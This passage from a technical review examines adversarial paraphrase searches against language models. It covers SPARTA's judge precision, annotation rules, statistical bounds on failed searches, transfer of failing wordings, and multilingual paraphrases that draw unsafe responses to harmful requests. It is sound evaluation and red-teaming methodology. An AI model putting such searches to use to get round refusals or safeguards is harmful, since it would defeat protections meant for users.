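Zinkovich's team tested the judges for SPARTA on 310 pairs of original and altered requests, which they labelled themselves. They compared two language models and three prompts, with and without two filters. One filter rejected variants that changed the capitalisation or final punctuation, and the other applied the 0.825 similarity threshold. The table shows four of the combinations.

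| Judge | Prompt | Filters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Simple | No | 0.480 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-32B | With scale and examples | No | 0.530 | 0.946 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | With scale and examples | Yes | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Simple | Yes | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.687 |

Zinkovich and colleagues chose the combination in the third row, which has the highest F1. Its scores correspond to accepting 140 variants, including 94 of the 111 valid ones in the sample. The combination in the last row would suit a tester who wants few false failures, since only about a fifth of the variants it accepted were invalid.

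The judges often accepted rewordings that read like riddles. One variant replaced "the sauce" with "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish" and is spread over the plate in a fairly fluid form, which could also describe oil or dressing. Another replaced "the youngest person" with the person nearest the start if everyone lined up in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues call this second rewording wordy and indirect, but it is also wrong, because the first person in that line would be the oldest.

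By contrast, people who checked 1,072 ordinary paraphrase pairs for Faghih and colleagues agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs. Those checks also combined a language model with a second filter, so the difference probably comes more from the variants than from the judges.

### Correcting the success rate

On the LISA-7B model and the LLMSeg-40k requests, SPARTA lowered the overlap between the marked area and the correct one by at least 5% for 48.7% of requests. If 67.1% of the variants behind those successes were valid, the corrected rate would be

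48.7% × 0.671 = 32.7%

or about 33%. With only 140 accepted variants behind the precision figure, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 29% to 36%.

This calculation assumes that the judge is as precise on SPARTA's reported successes as it was on the labelled sample. The sample mixed variants from five attacks and deliberately included 60 very long ones, partly because PAIR tended to write riddles. SPARTA's variants may be valid more often than those in the sample. However, the researchers tuned the similarity threshold on the same 310 pairs, so the measured precision is probably higher than it would be on new pairs.

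The researchers keep only the most damaging accepted variant of each request, which could increase the share of variants that have changed in meaning. Suppose each request has ten accepted variants, each with an independent 10% chance of having changed in meaning, and a changed variant always does more damage than a faithful one. The chance that at least one of the ten has changed is about 65%, so about 65% of the reported variants would be invalid, compared with 10% of the accepted ones.

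The true rate could be higher than 33% for two reasons. When the most damaging variant of a request is invalid, another variant may be valid and still lower the overlap by 5%. The judge also rejects about 15% of valid variants.

Differences in precision could also distort comparisons between attacks. A single paraphrase by Qwen3-32B succeeded on 30.9% of the same requests. If all of those paraphrases were valid and SPARTA's precision was 67.1%, SPARTA's lead would shrink from about 18 percentage points to 2. Zinkovich and colleagues don't report precision separately for each attack. Morris and colleagues found that this kind of difference explained why TextFooler's published success rate was higher than an earlier attack's. When both had to follow the same rules, the earlier attack did slightly better.

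### Human annotation

Every other check is measured against labels from people, who don't always agree. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators assess whether 4,452 rewrites followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Two annotators agreed well on rewrites in a formal style (kappa of 0.75 to 0.79) but poorly on synonym changes (0.16 to 0.23), where they mostly disagreed about whether the result sounded natural. It therefore makes sense to ask about meaning and naturalness separately.

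The wording of the question put to annotators matters too. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Faghih's annotators decided whether two versions "ask the exact same thing" and could replace each other without changing the desired answer. The more detailed instructions in *Hallucination-R1* required annotators to reject a paraphrase that added, removed or changed an important entity, relation or condition, or the intent that determines the answer.

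Annotators should not see the target's responses, because a strange response may make them look harder for a difference between the requests. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions*, the annotators worked independently and finished before the researchers tested any agent. They also didn't know which label would favour the benchmark, although they belonged to the same research group.

Annotators also need to know the language and dialect well. Chataigner's team included rewrites in African American English, but none of their annotators had formal expertise in it. When Frank and Afli had people rate ordinary machine-written paraphrases from 0 to 5, 30% of the Hausa paraphrases and 16% of the French ones scored below 3.

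### When a different answer may be right

Two requests can have the same literal meaning but require different answers. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In a test of rewording, checking whether the same answer would be right for both versions is therefore more useful than checking whether their literal meanings match.

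Politeness is usually the easiest case. "Tell me the boiling point of ethanol" and "Could you please tell me the boiling point of ethanol?" should get the same temperature, though the second may get a warmer reply. That difference matters if the test is about tone, as it might be for a customer service assistant. The rewritten advice about alcohol in the reward-model study raised the same problem.

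Emphasis can change what a complete answer should include. "Did Anna send the invoice?" leaves open whether anyone sent it, while "Was it Anna who sent the invoice?" suggests that somebody did. If Ben sent it, "No" is an adequate answer to the first question, but an answer to the second should also name him. A tester who scores only yes or no can treat the two questions as equivalent.

It is harder to check that a variant keeps the original's implied purpose, especially in tests of refusals. "What dose of this drug is dangerous?" and "How much of this drug would it take to hurt someone?" have much the same answer, but the second hints at a plan to cause harm. An assistant that answers the first and refuses the second may be behaving as its developers intended. The tester should count this as a failure only if the test's rules require the assistant to ignore the hint.

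A variant can also remove an ambiguity. "What is the largest city in Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" are both reasonable answers. If the variant says "the US state of Georgia", the model is right to change its answer from "Tbilisi" to "Atlanta".

Annotators need a third label, "unclear", for cases the rules don't settle. The tester can then report two failure rates, one with the unclear cases and one without them. A large gap between the two would mean the result depends heavily on how one defines a paraphrase.

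### A checking procedure

A tester could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the search, write down what a variant may change and what it must keep, such as names, numbers, negations, conditions and purpose. Include rulings on a few borderline examples.
2. Run a small trial search and have people label about 200 of its variants, including many that changed the target's behaviour. Use half of them to choose the judge, prompt and thresholds, and the other half to measure precision and recall.
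3. In the full search, turn each variant into plain text and reject it if a question has become a statement or an instruction has disappeared. Flag any changes to numbers, names and negations for closer inspection.
4. Give the remaining variants to two judges from different model families that played no part in the search, without showing them the target's responses. Discard a variant if either judge rejects it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used this rule and did not repair rejected rewrites.
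5. Have three people label the most damaging accepted variant of each request, again without seeing the responses. Mix in harmless variants and some with deliberate errors, to check that the annotators are paying attention.
6. If they reject a variant, move to the next most damaging one for that request, and set a limit in advance on how many to try.
7. If there are too many variants to label, draw a random sample from the reported failures and use its precision to correct the failure rate. If 80 of 100 sampled failures are valid, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%.
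8. Publish the rules, the number of variants rejected at each stage, and the pairs themselves, so that readers can judge the borderline cases.

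## What a found failure shows and what a failed search leaves open

A single rewording that keeps the original meaning but changes a model's behaviour proves that the model is not robust to rewording. A search that finds no such rewording shows only that none of the candidates it tried was one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who analyse this asymmetry mathematically, point out that the model may still be extremely sensitive to wordings the search didn't try.

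### Failures in text, failures in embeddings and no failures

The strongest result is a decoded variant that passes the meaning checks and changes the behaviour more often than rerunning the original does. Anyone with access to the model can reproduce it by entering both versions, whatever method the tester used to find it. But it doesn't show how often users will run into the problem. SPARTA tries 3,200 sentences per request and keeps the most damaging one, which may be a wording that almost nobody would choose.

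If the behaviour changes only for a continuous variant, the tester has learned something about the model's internal calculations but hasn't found a wording that fails, and there may be none nearby. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Even the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one of their numbers, while the paper's proofs cover changes of only 0.001 to 0.002 in each number. The proofs therefore don't cover replacing one word with another, and a failure within the same limit wouldn't correspond to any text except the original.

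Larger perturbations can have the same problem. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) maps perturbed embeddings back to their nearest tokens and reports that a model's representations can change substantially while the tokens stay the same. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), an optimised embedding was usually farther from the nearest real tokens than it could move without losing its effect.

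Continuous failures still provide some information. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 versions of one model and found that those more vulnerable to perturbed embeddings and hidden states also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. A smaller comparison of nine models showed no clear relationship. A continuous failure is a good reason to try another decoder or a longer search, but a tester should count it separately from blind spots.

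When a search finds no failures, either the model is robust or the search is too weak. The tester can't tell which from the result alone and needs separate evidence of how strong the search is.

### Testing the search itself

In research on images, weak searches have often misled people. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test that plants a failure and checks whether an attack can find it. They keep all of a classifier except its last layer. For one picture, they sample some slightly perturbed versions well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at the limit, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Each sampled version at the limit is now a known adversarial example, because it is permitted but gets a different label from the original. They also try random perturbations, because if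 those succeed, the planted failure is too easy to find.

Zimmermann's team applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and in 11 of them the original attack was too weak to pass. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team broke the remaining two with stronger attacks.

A tester could check the search by training a copy of the target model to misbehave on one ordinary phrasing of each request, then running the search on the copy. If the search misses most of these planted faults, finding nothing in the original model is little evidence that it has no faults. Success on the copy is weaker evidence about the search than failure, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

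Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains how to weigh a failed search using such a control. Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of faulty models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is faulty fall by a factor of nine, because an acceptable model produces that result 90% of the time and a faulty one only 10%. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5. A high success rate against faulty models is therefore not enough to make a failed search strong evidence that a model is acceptable. A search could appear to succeed against almost any model if its meaning checks let through many requests whose meaning had changed.

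Some checks take less work and need no planted failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more failures. If it does, the original search stopped too early. The paper also recommends raising the limit on the perturbation until the attack nearly always succeeds. In a test of rewording, removing the limit on changes in meaning would let the search change the question entirely, so a search that still can't change the answer is probably broken. Another warning sign is a gradient search that finds fewer failures than a search without gradients, because the model's gradients may point in unhelpful directions.

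### How much a small search misses

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured how the number of candidate paraphrases affects the result for FinBERT, the financial classifier. For each of 185 sentences, they drew between four and 25 paraphrases at random and checked whether any of them changed the label within the meaning budget. They then repeated the check with all the available paraphrases, typically about 35. The table gives the rates at the most generous budgets. The last column, calculated from those rates, is the share of sentences that passed the smaller test but would have failed the full one.

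| Candidates tried | Sentences whose label changed | Passing sentences that fail when all are tried |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 31% |
| 25 | 31% | 12% |
| All | 39% | – |
| Prediction of the linear model | 97% | – |

Nearly a third of the sentences that looked stable with four candidate paraphrases turned out to be unstable. The rate was still rising when the paraphrases ran out, with the last ten or so adding eight percentage points.

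Adding candidates reveals fewer new failures than it would if all sentences were equally fragile. If every paraphrase had the same independent chance of changing the label, a failure rate of 11% with four candidates would imply about 52% with 25. The actual rate was 31%, which suggests that some sentences fail on many paraphrases while others rarely fail. *Hallucination-R1* shows the same pattern with questions about simple facts. GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when given one paraphrase, and on 26.0% when given five. Equal, independent chances would have given 41% with five. An extra candidate is therefore probably less useful on a request that has already passed many, though it still has some value.

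One of the two causes of the gap between 39% and 97% is poor coverage. For each sentence, the researchers took the direction that moves the classifier's score towards the decision boundary fastest for a given change of meaning. They measured the longest stretch of that line with no candidates, as a share of the budget. A value of 1 means the whole line is empty. The median stayed at 1 up to a budget of about 0.35, then settled near 0.83. At a budget of 0.6, a share of 0.83 is an empty stretch of about 0.5.

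The other cause is that the linear model predicts too many failures. It does not include the levelling off seen in the soft-token version, and it can combine paraphrases in ways that may not correspond to any sentence, such as moving part of the way towards one paraphrase and away from another.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari don't estimate how much of the gap comes from each of the two causes, so the 58 percentage points are not a count of undiscovered blind spots. The 39% is also uncertain because it conflicts with the paper's count of 184 flipped sentences. If both counts used the same definition and budget, the linear prediction would be nearly right and the search result far too low.

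### When a failed search would be enough

A failed search could rule out blind spots if its candidates were packed closely enough. The permitted rewordings can be pictured as a region around the original, with one dimension for each independent way of rewording it. The candidates cover this region if every point in it, apart from a thin outer layer, lies within a small distance d of a candidate. Any wording the search missed is then close to one it tried, and the two should receive similar scores.

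Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a version of this for the linear model. If the candidates cover the region and none of them changes the decision, then no permitted rewording within a slightly smaller budget, η − 2d, can change it. With η = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the guarantee holds up to a budget of 0.4.

The number of candidates this requires grows exponentially with the number of directions, because each extra direction multiplies the volume of the region by more than it multiplies the volume near a candidate. If d is a tenth of the budget, covering one direction takes at least nine candidates, and covering two takes at least 81. Covering the 32 directions in the soft-token version of the FinBERT test would take at least 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰.

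Sampling at random doesn't avoid this growth. The proof for random candidates also requires that the sampler can reach every part of the region, and a paraphrase generator can't do that because it produces separate sentences. A tester doesn't strictly need a complete cover, though. A gap in the cover is harmless if it contains no faithful sentence, but nobody has a way to list the sentences in it.

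In the linear model, a search aimed at one readout can ignore every direction except the one that changes that readout's score fastest per unit of change in meaning. If five candidates are spaced evenly along this line, every point on it is within a tenth of the budget of a candidate. At least one candidate then achieves 90% or more of the largest possible change in score, whether the region has two directions or 32.

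This works only if there are sentences close to the line, and most of the line had none of FinBERT's paraphrases near it. The direction also depends on the readout, so a search for wordings that turn "positive" into "neutral" may miss those that turn it into "negative". In a real model, the search has to keep recalculating the direction.

### No failures in 100 trials

Without a cover, a tester can still limit how often the procedure is likely to find a failure. Suppose the tester draws n requests at random from a large collection, runs the full search on each and finds nothing. If the search would find a failure for a share p of the collection, the chance of finding none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

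p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 requests, the limit is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3%. A true failure rate above this would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of requests, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, a limit of 1% takes about 300 requests, and 0.1% about 3,000.

If the search finds failures, the tester can bound the failure rate with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for counts that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to samples of model output. For example, two failures in 100 requests give an upper limit of about 6.2%.

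Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial because the search uses each result to choose the next candidate. If a search tries 3,200 sentences on each of 100 requests, there are 100 trials. The easiest mistake is to count every sentence as a trial, which would give 320,000 trials and change the limit from 3% to about one in 107,000.

Related requests also make the limit too optimistic. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of trials by

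1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of requests in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 100 requests come from ten templates used ten times each, and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 53 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5.5%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final figure. A run without failures can't supply an estimate of ρ, since all its results are the same, so the tester has to take one from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

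The 3% limit applies only to this search, with its budget, decoder and checks. It doesn't limit the share of requests that have a blind spot, because a stronger search might find one in every request. It also doesn't show that any particular request is safe. If the judge that checks meaning wrongly rejects 15% of valid variants, as SPARTA's judge did, and each fragile request has only one failing variant, the limit for the same search with a perfect judge would be about 3.5%.

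The result of a failed search also applies only to requests like those in the collection. Kaur notes that unless we assume some link between the test requests and those users send, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use. Even a well-chosen sample may be far too small to reveal rare problems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that evaluations usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

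That paper suggests a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures. It estimates each query's probability of producing a bad response, rather than recording only whether one occurred. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so 1,000 queries can help forecast the highest probability among 100,000. A tester of rewording could similarly record how close each failed search came to changing the decision. A refusal whose probability never falls below 99% is more reassuring than one whose probability falls to 51%, although both count as passes.

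### What to report

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend describing the search procedure with every failed attack, since results are hard to compare when the search isn't specified. The table combines their advice with points from Carlini and colleagues, Kaur, and the earlier steps of the test.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's version and settings, and whether the search used gradients, confidence scores or only text | A black-box search may miss what a white-box search would find |
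| Meaning budget | The reference model, the limit and the results at several limits | A generous limit produces more failures, some of them false |
| Candidates | The number tried on each request, the number of rounds and the rule for stopping | More attempts find more failures even without guidance |
| Decoder | The method, and how the target responds to the decoded text when there is no perturbation | The decoder may cause the failure or hide it |
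| Checks | The rules for meaning, the judges' precision and recall, and the noise floor | Errors can create false failures or discard real ones |
| Trials | How the tester chose the requests, how many there were and which are related | The upper limit depends on the number of independent trials |
| Control | The share of planted failures found, and the result of ordinary paraphrasing with as many attempts | A weak search makes any model look stable |
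| Failed searches | Every request without a failure, the closest score reached, and any failures that occurred only in embeddings | A list of successes doesn't give a rate |

When a tester runs several searches, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as a failure if any of the searches makes it fail, instead of reporting the failure rate of the most successful search alone.

Developers often leave out even the basic counts of failures and trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both exact counts.

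## What the test says about generalisation

Testers search around a few hundred requests to learn how a model will treat millions of others. If rewording doesn't change the model's behaviour near the tested requests, they hope to infer that it won't near new ones either, and that the model will handle those new requests properly. A search that finds no failures supports this only for requests from the same collection and for the perturbed inputs it tried. To draw a broader conclusion, a tester needs to know whether the results carry over to other models and data, whether the perturbed inputs resemble what people write, and whether consistent behaviour is also correct.

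### Whether failing wordings transfer between models

Cao and colleagues looked for wordings that every model handles badly. They compared eleven wordings of each request. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, and the three Llama models for 2%. Neither figure is far above chance, which would be 9% (one in 11) for two models and 0.8% (one in 121) for three.

They also compared the models' full rankings of the eleven wordings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was higher within each family than across all seven models, so they concluded that related models agree moderately. But W also rises when there are fewer models, since its average for random rankings is 1/m, where m is the number of models. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting W into the average rank correlation between pairs of models, (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

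| Models compared | Kendall's W | W expected by chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three Llama models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| One 7B model each from Llama, Gemma and Mistral | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

On this measure, related models agree hardly more than unrelated ones. The models also differed in which requests were fragile, meaning that the best and worst scores were far apart. Of the requests that were fragile for at least one model in a pair, on average fewer than a fifth were fragile for both.

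Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the worst of eleven wordings could change if the same model were run twice. The results therefore don't show that each model has its own consistent weaknesses. Running every wording several times on each model would settle this.

A small test of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, received five wordings of a rule for choosing which inherited records to verify. Two of the rewordings each clearly changed one model's behaviour, in opposite directions. With 40 runs for each version, noise is a less likely explanation here, but the study covers only one rule and makes no claim about wordings in general.

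*Hallucination-R1* provides the best evidence for transfer. Its rewriter was trained only against Qwen2.5-3B, but its paraphrases also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer. On TruthfulQA, a single paraphrase of each question made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 48.0% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B on 55.1%. Before training, the same rewriter had caused failures on 32.9% and 34.0%, respectively. It seems to have learned ways of making questions harder for small models in general, rather than weaknesses specific to Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-5 failed far less often.

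Models with similar failure rates don't necessarily fail on the same wordings. If two models each failed on a random half of the questions, their failures would overlap on only about a quarter of the questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B by similar amounts, between 6 and 10 percentage points, but this doesn't show that the two models failed on the same paraphrases. A confusing style can affect many models even if each fails on different sentences.

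### Finding faults and comparing models

A search that adapts to one model is useful for repairing that model because it targets that model's faults, but the sentences it finds make a poor benchmark for comparing models. Suppose two models each fail on a random 5% of wordings, independently of each other. If a tester collects 100 wordings on which the first model fails and gives them to both, the first will fail on all 100 and the second on about five, even though the models are equally robust.

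Running a separate search on each model removes this bias but adds another, because a search method may work better on one model than on another. A common benchmark needs wordings written without looking at any model's answers. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, GPT-4o mini wrote five such paraphrases for nearly all of 53,966 questions. According to Faghih and colleagues' summary, scores dropped significantly but the ranking of models stayed largely intact.

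Rankings based on other measures are less stable. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much 29 models gained from reasoning step by step, compared with giving just an answer. Rewording the request for just an answer reversed the order of 13.2% of pairs of models on school mathematics problems and 9.3% on harder ones. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) examined instructions to write an exact number of words. All five annotators read two of the wordings as the same requirement, yet models complied 12.2 percentage points less often with one than with the other, and the order of the models changed between wordings. Even a neutral benchmark should therefore use several wordings and report how much the ranking changes.

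### Robustness on one dataset and on another

Zinkovich and colleagues took six models that mark areas of pictures and ranked them by how well they withstood a combined attack. This attack used the most damaging accepted paraphrase from SPARTA and three other methods. The table gives the attack's mean success rate, so lower numbers mean greater robustness. The last two columns give other measures for ReasonSeg.

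| Model | LLMSeg-40k, combined | ReasonSeg, combined | ReasonSeg, SPARTA alone | ReasonSeg, requests losing at least 5% of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 38.8 | 43.6 | 25.8 | 78.5% |
| LISA-explanatory-7B | 36.6 | 33.2 | 14.0 | 67.0% |
| LISA-13B | 33.2 | 30.1 | 16.3 | 66.0% |
| LISA-explanatory-13B | 32.4 | 29.6 | 17.5 | 64.6% |
| LISA++-7B | 26.3 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 63.9% |
| GSVA-13B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 22.7 | 72.8% |

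LISA++ was the most robust model on LLMSeg-40k but only fourth on ReasonSeg, where LISA-explanatory-13B came first. Zinkovich and colleagues conclude that no model is best on both datasets. Yet the other five models kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.9), so most of the ranking carried over.

The fall of LISA++ also depends on how one measures robustness. On ReasonSeg, it had the smallest share of requests that lost at least 5% of the overlap, though its lead of 0.7 points is too small to be meaningful with 300 requests. Against SPARTA alone, LISA++ came second and LISA-explanatory-13B fourth. Its low combined rank comes largely from PAIR, which did more damage to LISA++ than to any other model on ReasonSeg. PAIR tended to write riddles that the judge accepted, so some of those failures may be invalid. A robustness ranking therefore applies only to a particular dataset, attack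 and threshold, and someone choosing between models should test them on requests from the intended application.

Some failures recur across datasets. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to state its confidence in each answer as a number. With one paraphrase of the prompt, a program could read the number in only 0.2% to 42.4% of replies, depending on the dataset, but with another version it could read the number in at least 95% of replies on all five datasets. Some of the unreadable replies may have stated a confidence in a form the program didn't recognise, but the prompt's wording clearly caused the problem, because it appeared with reviews, news stories and science questions.

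A tester can check whether a fault is general by applying the same rewording to requests from several datasets. The fault is general if turning a request into a question causes failures across all the datasets, but it is probably local if only a request about sauce fails.

### Realistic and unrealistic perturbations

Nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static. Plausible pictures lie on a thin surface within the space of all arrangements, and researchers call this surface the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial images lie on the manifold, and how a classifier's failures on and off it relate to its accuracy on new images.

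To answer this, they built a dataset whose surface they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. A short list of settings, z, determined each image, and a decoder turned the settings into pixels. They then compared two attacks:

- The ordinary attack changes the pixels directly, looking for a small δ that makes the classifier f mislabel x + δ.
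- The realistic attack changes the settings, looking for a small ζ that makes f mislabel dec(z + ζ), where "dec" is the decoder.

The researchers took each image that the ordinary attack produced and searched for the nearest image on the surface. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle. The realistic attack produced letters with a different slant or rotation. These were harder to find, but people could still read them.

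Next, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on new images and the realistic attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that realistic adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new inputs like those in the training data, while robustness to unrealistic ones is mostly separate from generalisation.

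In text, the token nearest to a slightly perturbed embedding is usually the original one, just as the nearest realistic image was usually the original image. SPARTA works like the realistic attack, since it changes the numbers that represent a sentence and decodes the result. If the argument carries over, failures on decoded variants provide some evidence about accuracy on new requests, but stability under continuous perturbations provides very little.

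One obstacle is that a perturbation can change the correct answer. For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that a perturbed "A" would remain an "A". The equivalent for text would be a decoder that could produce only rewordings of one request. SONAR can produce any sentence, so its output must be checked separately to confirm that the meaning is the same.

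Their argument also assumes that realistic examples have a non-zero probability of occurring. Almost any grammatical sentence meets that condition, including a riddle that asks for "the sauce" without naming it. But a wording that one user in a billion would choose adds almost nothing to the error rate in use. The link was already weaker for pictures of clothing, where the decoded images were less like the classifier's real mistakes. Text decoders have the same weakness when they produce unnatural sentences, so testers should ask people both whether a failing variant keeps the meaning and whether they might write it themselves.

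Nobody knows what the surface of realistic text looks like, if there is one. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) models small patches of embeddings around sets of controlled paraphrases, without assuming that all texts lie on a single surface. These patches may be enough to decide whether a variant is a rewording of a given request, but they don't measure how likely the variant is overall.

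The central experiment would train the same language model on increasing amounts of data and measure whether its accuracy and its robustness to realistic rewording rise together. Comparisons between existing models are a poor substitute because differences in design and training method can change the relationship. The results of such comparisons are mixed. On a set of simple factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as accurate as Qwen2.5-3B (43.0% against 21.3%), but a single paraphrase from *Hallucination-R1* made them fail on similar shares of the questions they had got right (38.1% and 40.1%). GPT-5 was 54.9% accurate and failed on 9.9% of the questions it had got right.

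The argument therefore carries over to text in only one direction. A model that fails on a faithful wording people would plausibly use has made a generalisation error, almost by definition. But there is still no evidence from text that a model with few such failures will be accurate on new requests, and even in images the claim covered only new examples from the same source.

### Failing to react when the meaning changes

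A classifier that labels every sentence "neutral" would pass any test of rewording, because its label would never change. A real model can make a milder version of this error by ignoring a change that should alter its answer. The search can't reveal this, since it counts only changes in behaviour as failures and rejects sentences whose meaning has changed.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. For an input x that the model f labels correctly, an altered input x* is one of these if

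f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

where O gives the label that people would choose. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, which overly stable models still labelled as a 3.

They show that the usual way of testing robustness can reward this error. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently is at a distance of 0.3 from the original. A model that gives the same label to everything within 0.4 must be wrong about that image. Reducing the limit to 0.2 avoids the problem, but the test then misses failures on harmless changes further away.

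In one test, they used a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test images correctly as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers altered images by hand within that limit, people saw a different digit in 88% of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. When a program made the alterations, people saw a different digit in 37% of the images, and the classifier agreed with them on 60%. In the team's experiments, more robust models disagreed with people more often.

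A distance measure would solve this if it always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Sentence embeddings don't meet this condition, as the reversed drug instruction showed. A model that behaved identically everywhere within a typical meaning budget would treat both versions of that instruction alike.

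FinBERT makes both kinds of error, often changing its label after a paraphrase and usually keeping it after a reversal of meaning. When Cioboata and Bildea inverted a key financial term, FinBERT kept its label for 191 of the 213 sentences it had labelled positive and 94 of the 100 it had labelled negative. It still labelled a sentence positive after "operating profit rose" became "operating cost rose", and negative after a company's falling earnings became falling losses. A developer who looked only at the paraphrases might train FinBERT to change its label less readily, and so make it miss more reversals of meaning.

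These figures are upper estimates of the errors, because Cioboata and Bildea count every unchanged label as a failure, even if the first label was wrong. If FinBERT had wrongly labelled a sentence negative and the inversion then made it negative, the unchanged label would be correct.

Language models can also look stable under rewording if the test includes no negative questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports average accuracies of 67.6% to 71.4% across five affirmative ways of asking whether a conclusion follows. For negative questions such as "Is it not correct that...?", the range was 29.2% to 58.4%.

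To catch both errors, a tester can pair each request with a faithful rewording and a version that has a small but important change, such as a new dose, a negation or a different condition. The model passes only if it keeps its answer for the rewording and changes it correctly for the altered version. The "neutral" classifier would fail every case where the label should change.

The two errors can interact, so it helps to test several wordings of the altered version too. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received engineering problems about beams, some with a flaw that made part of the answer invalid. The ordinary rule asked the model to decline only if it couldn't give a valid answer, and under it the model rejected 3 of 20 flawed problems. After the researchers reworded the rule, it rejected 10 of 20. It rejected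 no valid problems under either rule. The rewording was partly a clarification, because other parts of each problem did have valid answers. Much of the apparent failure to notice the flaw came from how the question allowed the model to report it.

### Rewordings outside the searched region

A search in English doesn't cover other languages, even though translation is a kind of rewording and Zhou and colleagues included one among their five forms. Translating the English test isn't enough either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares a translated version of each harmful request with two paraphrases in the same language, across 44 languages. The paraphrases drew unsafe responses more often in 43 of the languages for Olmo-3.1-32B (11.2% against 9.3% overall) and in 35 for Llama-3.3-70B (6.1% against 5.1%). The differences for individual requests were larger than these averages suggest,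 and they went both ways. Where the two rates differed for a given request and language, the translation drew unsafe responses more often in over a third of cases for both models.

Each language therefore needs its own rewordings, preferably from native speakers, and its own noise floor and meaning checks. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, checks meaning with a multilingual embedding model, and warns that the model can rate very short Bangla texts as closer in meaning than they are. A similarity threshold chosen on English sentences could let through many short Bangla rewordings that change the meaning, which would produce false failures.

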